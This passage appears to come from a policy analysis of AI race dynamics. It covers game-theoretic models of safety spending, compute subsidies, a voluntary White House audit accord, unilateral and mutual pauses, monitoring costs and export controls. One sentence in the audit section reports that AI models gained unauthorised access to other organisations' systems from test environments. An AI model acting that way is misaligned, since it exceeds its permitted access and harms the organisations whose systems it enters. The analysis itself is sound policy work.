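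More recent work measures support for regulation without varying the threat. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and finds the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States. Support was higher among people who thought AI very risky but did not differ by political ideology. The strong support in China and the United States, the two main rivals, weakens the claim that rivalry has turned voters against safety, though support might be even higher without the rivalry.

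### Other reasons for low safety spending

Labs might spend little on safety even if no government saw AI as a weapon. For each of four explanations, the table shows how safety spending should change if one cause of pressure disappeared.

| Main reason for low spending | American labs accept a common rule | Rivalry with China ends |
|---|---|---|
| Military rivalry | Rises only if the government allows it | Rises |
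| Commercial competition | Rises | Changes little |
| Few good projects | Rises, but achieves little | Changes little |
| Disbelief in the risk | Labs would not agree to the rule | Changes little |

Commercial competition is the explanation for the rush with the most direct support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) blames a race for market share and investors' money, and Amodei writes of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". When Amodei explained why six weeks mattered, he compared Anthropic with other American labs. He also thinks coordination could slow development without the United States losing its lead, which would be impossible if China were the only reason to hurry. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when it made the proposal, and a leader has the most to gain from a rule that slows everyone.

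The financial stakes are large enough to explain a good deal of haste. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40 per cent of the value of the American stock market to expectations about AI. It also lists the fear of losing the lead to China, as does a Fortune article (2026) about a letter in which lab employees asked for help in slowing down. The two pressures reinforce each other and push labs in the same direction, so their effects cannot be separated by looking at the overall level of safety spending.

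Lack of money is a poor explanation for low investment in AI safety, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of about $800 billion when it filed to sell shares. Safety and capability research therefore compete for compute, skilled staff and time. Safety research could also get its compute from the share used to serve customers, leaving capability research uncut. In Gan's companion paper, a rule that takes safety compute only from customers, and provides it early, comes within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. A lab that says the race leaves it no compute for safety may be partly protecting its sales.

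A shortage of good safety projects was a more plausible reason for low spending a few years ago than it is now. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, low safety spending may have been reasonable in 2023, but spending the same share today would be harder to defend.

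Labs may also be underinvesting in safety by mistake. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that they are all "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety even from a selfish point of view. Such a lab could do more safety work without falling behind, so it would need better judgment, not a treaty or a common rule. This is hard to reconcile with the models, in which every lab already chooses what is best for itself.

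According to the public record, Anthropic's safety compute has not shrunk in absolute terms, and a single lab can tolerate some delay. Anthropic accepted evaluators at once but made larger limits on its speed conditional on what rivals do, as one would expect if competition were holding it back. To determine whether American or Chinese competitors are the cause, researchers would need to see how labs respond to an event that affects only one of the two rivalries, such as an enforceable speed limit on American labs alone. If those labs then moved compute into safety while China raced on, commercial competition would have been the main obstacle.

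## What policies and agreements change

Governments can make safety work cheaper, have labs' safety controls audited, limit how fast labs develop AI, or try to hold a rival back. Each policy changes a different term in the models. It may restore safety's share of resources, the amount spent on safety or the time available for it, sometimes while reducing another of these. Mergers, limits on resources and open publication mainly change the race between labs, as described earlier.

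### Cheaper compute

A government can subsidise all of a lab's compute or only the part that goes to safety. Jensen and colleagues model players who divide the compute they buy between safety and performance, and examine what happens when the price of compute changes. They find that if the players are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when performance grows faster with compute than safety does (θβ > α in the earlier notation).

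An example using their formulas shows why. Two identical players compete for a prize worth 1, and both pay for their compute whether or not they win. A disaster caused by either player would destroy the prize. Both α and β are 0.5, and the constant A is set so that the risk of disaster starts at 19 per cent.

| θ | What becomes half as expensive | Safety compute | Capability compute | Safety's share | Risk of disaster |
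|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing | – | – | 18% | 19% |
| 0.5 | All compute | +83% | +107% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.5 | Safety compute only | +68% | +7% | 26% | 15% |
| 2 | Nothing | – | – | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | All compute | +122% | +74% | 30% | 22% |
| 2 | Safety compute only | +77% | +13% | 34% | 16% |

When θ is 2 and all compute becomes cheaper, the players more than double their safety compute and raise its share of the total, but a disaster becomes more likely. This is because, at that value of θ, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall in proportion to capability compute and rise only with the square root of safety compute. When θ is 0.5, cheaper compute lowers both safety's share and the risk of disaster. So neither the amount of safety compute nor its share reliably shows whether a compute subsidy has reduced the risk.

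A subsidy for safety compute alone lowers the risk in both cases and restores both the share and the amount of safety compute. Capability compute also rises by 7 or 13 per cent, even though its price has not changed, because a prize that is more likely to survive is worth more effort. This increase offsets some of the benefit. Officials would also have to stop labs from labelling ordinary product work as safety, which is difficult when the same research makes a system both more reliable and more useful. A subsidy also does not give researchers more time to do the work.

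Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising only one player. If the subsidy is large enough, it can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, since the favoured player can be careful and still stay ahead. But helping a player that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by computing equilibria for particular parameter values, so a government would need to know a lot about the labs to pick the right one to help.

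### Audits without a speed limit

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 concerns how they control their models. ("Super intelligence" in its title means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.) According to the text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, each company should have four layers of protection:

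1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

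The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it acknowledges that Congress might later turn its terms into law. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

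The first deadlines fall at the end of 2026, when each company is to have a safety monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

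Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. A racing lab will delay another month only if the delay is worth at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Audits don't change the number of labs (N), their impatience (r), how much of the prize a lead wins (κ), or the prize itself (π). Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each lab could still choose its speed.

Audits can nevertheless lower the risk, as Gan accepts. If they led every lab to do more safety research, the chance of catastrophe in his model would fall, even after the labs gave up some of the added safety to go faster. The benefit could be larger, because the model leaves out monitoring itself. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. An auditor who found the weaknesses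 behind such incidents early would make a model less dangerous at any given level of capability, without delaying the next model.

An auditor who checks only whether controls work as the company intended could approve controls that are too weak. Common standards would help, and the companies might agree on them at their regular meetings. But Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, even though they would cover only safety standards.

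The accord will probably increase what companies spend on safety, since teams and auditors cost money, but it does not commit them to giving safety a particular share of their resources or extra time. Auditors with access to records of compute use could later help enforce a speed limit. In Gan's model, a voluntary limit would not last, because every lab would gain by breaking it.

### When one country slows down alone

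A rule covering all American labs would not bind Chinese ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long a leading country can pause before a follower six months behind catches up.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. Suppose that borrowed ideas close a fraction δ (delta) of the gap each month, and that the follower initially gets u times as much progress from them as from its own research. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches up with a halted leader after

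ln(1 + u) / δ

months. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2 per cent, that is 12 months. The follower closes about 70 per cent of the gap in the first six months. By then it has fewer ideas left to borrow, and it needs another six months for the rest.

Gan assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, and calculates how much borrowing from the leader they imply. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, borrowing supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If it borrowed less, the leader would have less time before the follower caught up.

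The table shows the chance of a catastrophe in either country when the leader adopts various policies and the follower keeps racing. In the first column of results, the danger ends when one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it can then protect the world from the other's AI. In the second, the follower's takeoff remains dangerous until it is complete.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Follower's danger continues |
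|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% research and 25% safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 25% safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |

A pause gives labs more time, and it also restores the amount of safety work if they move compute to that work. The second row shows the possible gain and how much it depends on what happens after the leader finishes. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, a year of restraint by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

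The last two policies make catastrophe more likely if the danger ends once the first country completes the takeoff period. If no other country were developing AI, they would lower the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent. But both slow the leader mainly near the end of that period, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to narrow the gap with dangerous systems of its own. The follower's contribution to the chance of catastrophe rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule about older models.

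Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research is a mild version of the rule about older models. Gan's version imposes a lag of months, closer to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Gan's result gives a reason to prefer a rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, though it is not a forecast for either proposal. A fixed split of 5 per cent research and 25 per cent safety spreads the delay this way and restores both safety's share and its time.

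Foreign competition also rules out the very slow pace that would suit the labs if they competed only with one another. At a research share of 0.06 per cent, the follower would take the lead after about 14 months. If safety stays at 5 per cent, the best constant research share is 2.5 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is then 57 per cent.

### What a mutual pause requires

Both countries can keep their relative positions if they pause together. Where fear of a catastrophe is not enough to make each of them pause in its own interest, each must be able to detect cheating and respond in time. Gan models this as a choice between pausing and secretly advancing, with these payoffs for one country before the cost of monitoring:

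| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

The numbers come from assumptions about each country's payoffs and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

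Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a secret programme, and let t be the number of months the other country has to respond. Cheating goes undiscovered for that long with probability e<sup>−mt</sup>. If inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A cheating country therefore expects

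1.0 + 2.2e<sup>−mt</sup>,

compared with 2.5 if it complies. Complying is at least as good if mt is 0.383 or more.

Monitoring at intensity m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. With these numbers, monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only if each country has at least 6.9 months to respond.

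At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months before a cheating follower would draw level. An m of 0.032 is enough to deter cheating, and it costs each country 0.86, out of a gain of 1.5 from the pause. Inspectors would then have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed in about two cases out of three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would require monitoring that cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the pause. A government that insists on near-certainty could therefore reject an agreement that is workable under the model.

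Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Affordable monitoring makes a pause possible, but the countries still have to expect each other to keep to it.

### Why time runs out

The gap between the countries' AI systems stays the same during a pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If compute doubles every six months, a secret programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. The country that is behind would then need 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12, and only 5.7 if it started after two years. As the time left to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until its cost exceeds what the countries gain by pausing.

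The table shows when that happens in a planned 36-month pause, with one change at a time.

| Terms of the pause | Response time needed, months | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
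| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |

Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent figure in his payoffs, which makes complying more attractive without changing the payoff from cheating. With monitoring at half the cost, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies.

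Gan chose the values of survival and control, the catastrophe probabilities, and the costs of development and monitoring for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. He also assumed that the follower would always take 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If growing compute shortens that time too, the baseline limit falls to 12.4 months. It falls to 10.8 months if the leader would gain 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half, because the follower then has less to lose by breaking the agreement.

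The assumed danger of a race matters just as much. When Gan replaces the catastrophe probabilities in his payoffs with the more extreme ones from his simulation, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. The finding that response time shrinks as compute grows is much more reliable than any of these dates.

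More evenly matched rivals have less time before the follower catches up. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and borrows nothing, catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement is possible with such a rival at the baseline cost of monitoring, but one becomes possible if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan tests these conditions against Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, train AI only in audited facilities, and make its research transparent. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

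A five-year pause is far longer than any limit in the table. But the limits assume that the cost of monitoring stays constant and that compute keeps growing, and both could change. By 2035, inspectors with six years' experience of checking data centres might do so cheaply. An agreement that also froze the stock of AI chips would stop the response time from shrinking, because only compute growth shortens it in the model.

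The main benefit of a mutual pause is time. Matched research would also increase safety work in the country that does less of it. If both countries comply for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 7 per cent, provided the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower's takeoff is still dangerous, the chance falls only to 79 per cent.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

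A leader can also try to give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines a bargain in which the leader in a dangerous technology shares knowledge with laggards to stop them from racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects their facilities to check that they do not divert material to weapons.

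Stafford and colleagues' model of leaders and laggards shows how such a bargain could work. When the cost of losing is 0.8, the laggard expects 0.42 from deploying its dangerous technology and 0.2 from holding back. If the leader values the outcomes in the same way, it expects 0.66 when the laggard deploys and gets 1 when the laggard holds back.

The leader and the laggard would together have 1.2 if the laggard waited and 1.08 if it deployed. The leader could therefore persuade the laggard to wait by sharing benefits worth 0.22 or slightly more, and would keep about 0.78. Their combined gain of 0.12 equals the expected loss from the disaster they avoid.

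The bargain becomes harder if the shared technology would help the laggard win after breaking its promise. Suppose it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 30 to 45 per cent and leaves the risk of disaster at 10 per cent. The laggard now expects a payoff of 0.54 from deploying, so the leader must offer it at least that much. This leaves the leader with at most 0.66, the same as without a deal. If the technology helped the laggard any more, the leader would do better to share nothing. Nuclear technology has carried a similar risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

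What the leader shares therefore matters. Medicines, or access to an AI service that the leader could switch off, would benefit a rival without helping it much in the race. Methods for training stronger models would narrow the gap and leave less time to respond to cheating. Safety knowledge is the most promising to share, provided that it does not also make systems more capable. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone would leave a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, that chance would fall to 47 per cent, even if the follower's takeoff remained dangerous to the end.

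An agreement that held would restore time for safety work, because the laggard would no longer be rushing and the leader would no longer need to stay ahead. If the two countries also shared safety knowledge, the same spending would protect both. Neither change would increase the share of either country's budget that goes to safety.

### Export controls

Export controls on AI chips are meant to give the leader more time by slowing the rival's own research. Guarding a lab's methods and model weights serves the same purpose by limiting what the rival can copy. In Gan's model, either policy lets the leader pause for longer.

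| Change to the follower | Time to catch up with a halted leader | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Borrows ideas half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

The figures again rest on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country finishes. Gan does not model what the policies cost or whether they are feasible, so the table does not show that security is a better investment than export controls.

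The extra time helps safety mostly if the leader uses it to pause. Halving the rate of borrowing lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 11 percentage points, and 7 of those come from the leader's longer pause. If a government treats a longer lead as a reason to press on, its labs get no extra time for safety research. Export controls don't directly increase the share or amount of investment that goes to safety.

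Chip controls may also make the rival more hostile. A country that cannot buy chips may conclude that it would be treated badly if it lost the race, which raises w, the harm it expects from losing. Chinese state media have already described Amodei's plan, which keeps the controls, as containment. Controls also give the rival a reason to build its own chip industry, which could speed up its research later.

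In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, increased hostility could cancel almost all of the safety benefit of export controls. Two evenly matched states with a hostility level (w) of 0.5 face a 60 per cent risk of disaster when κ is 10. If export controls open up a capability gap of 0.5 and change nothing else, the risk falls to 15 per cent. If the controls also raise w to 1 for both states, the risk is 58 per cent. When κ is 2, so that luck matters more, the same two changes raise the risk from zero to 8 per cent.

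These models do not estimate how much controls raise hostility, and a rival that already expects the worst may not become more hostile. A leader could also offer to relax the controls in return for restraint. But relaxing them would speed up the follower's research and give the leader less time to respond to cheating. An agreement that traded chips for a pause would therefore need cheaper or faster monitoring than one that left the controls in place.
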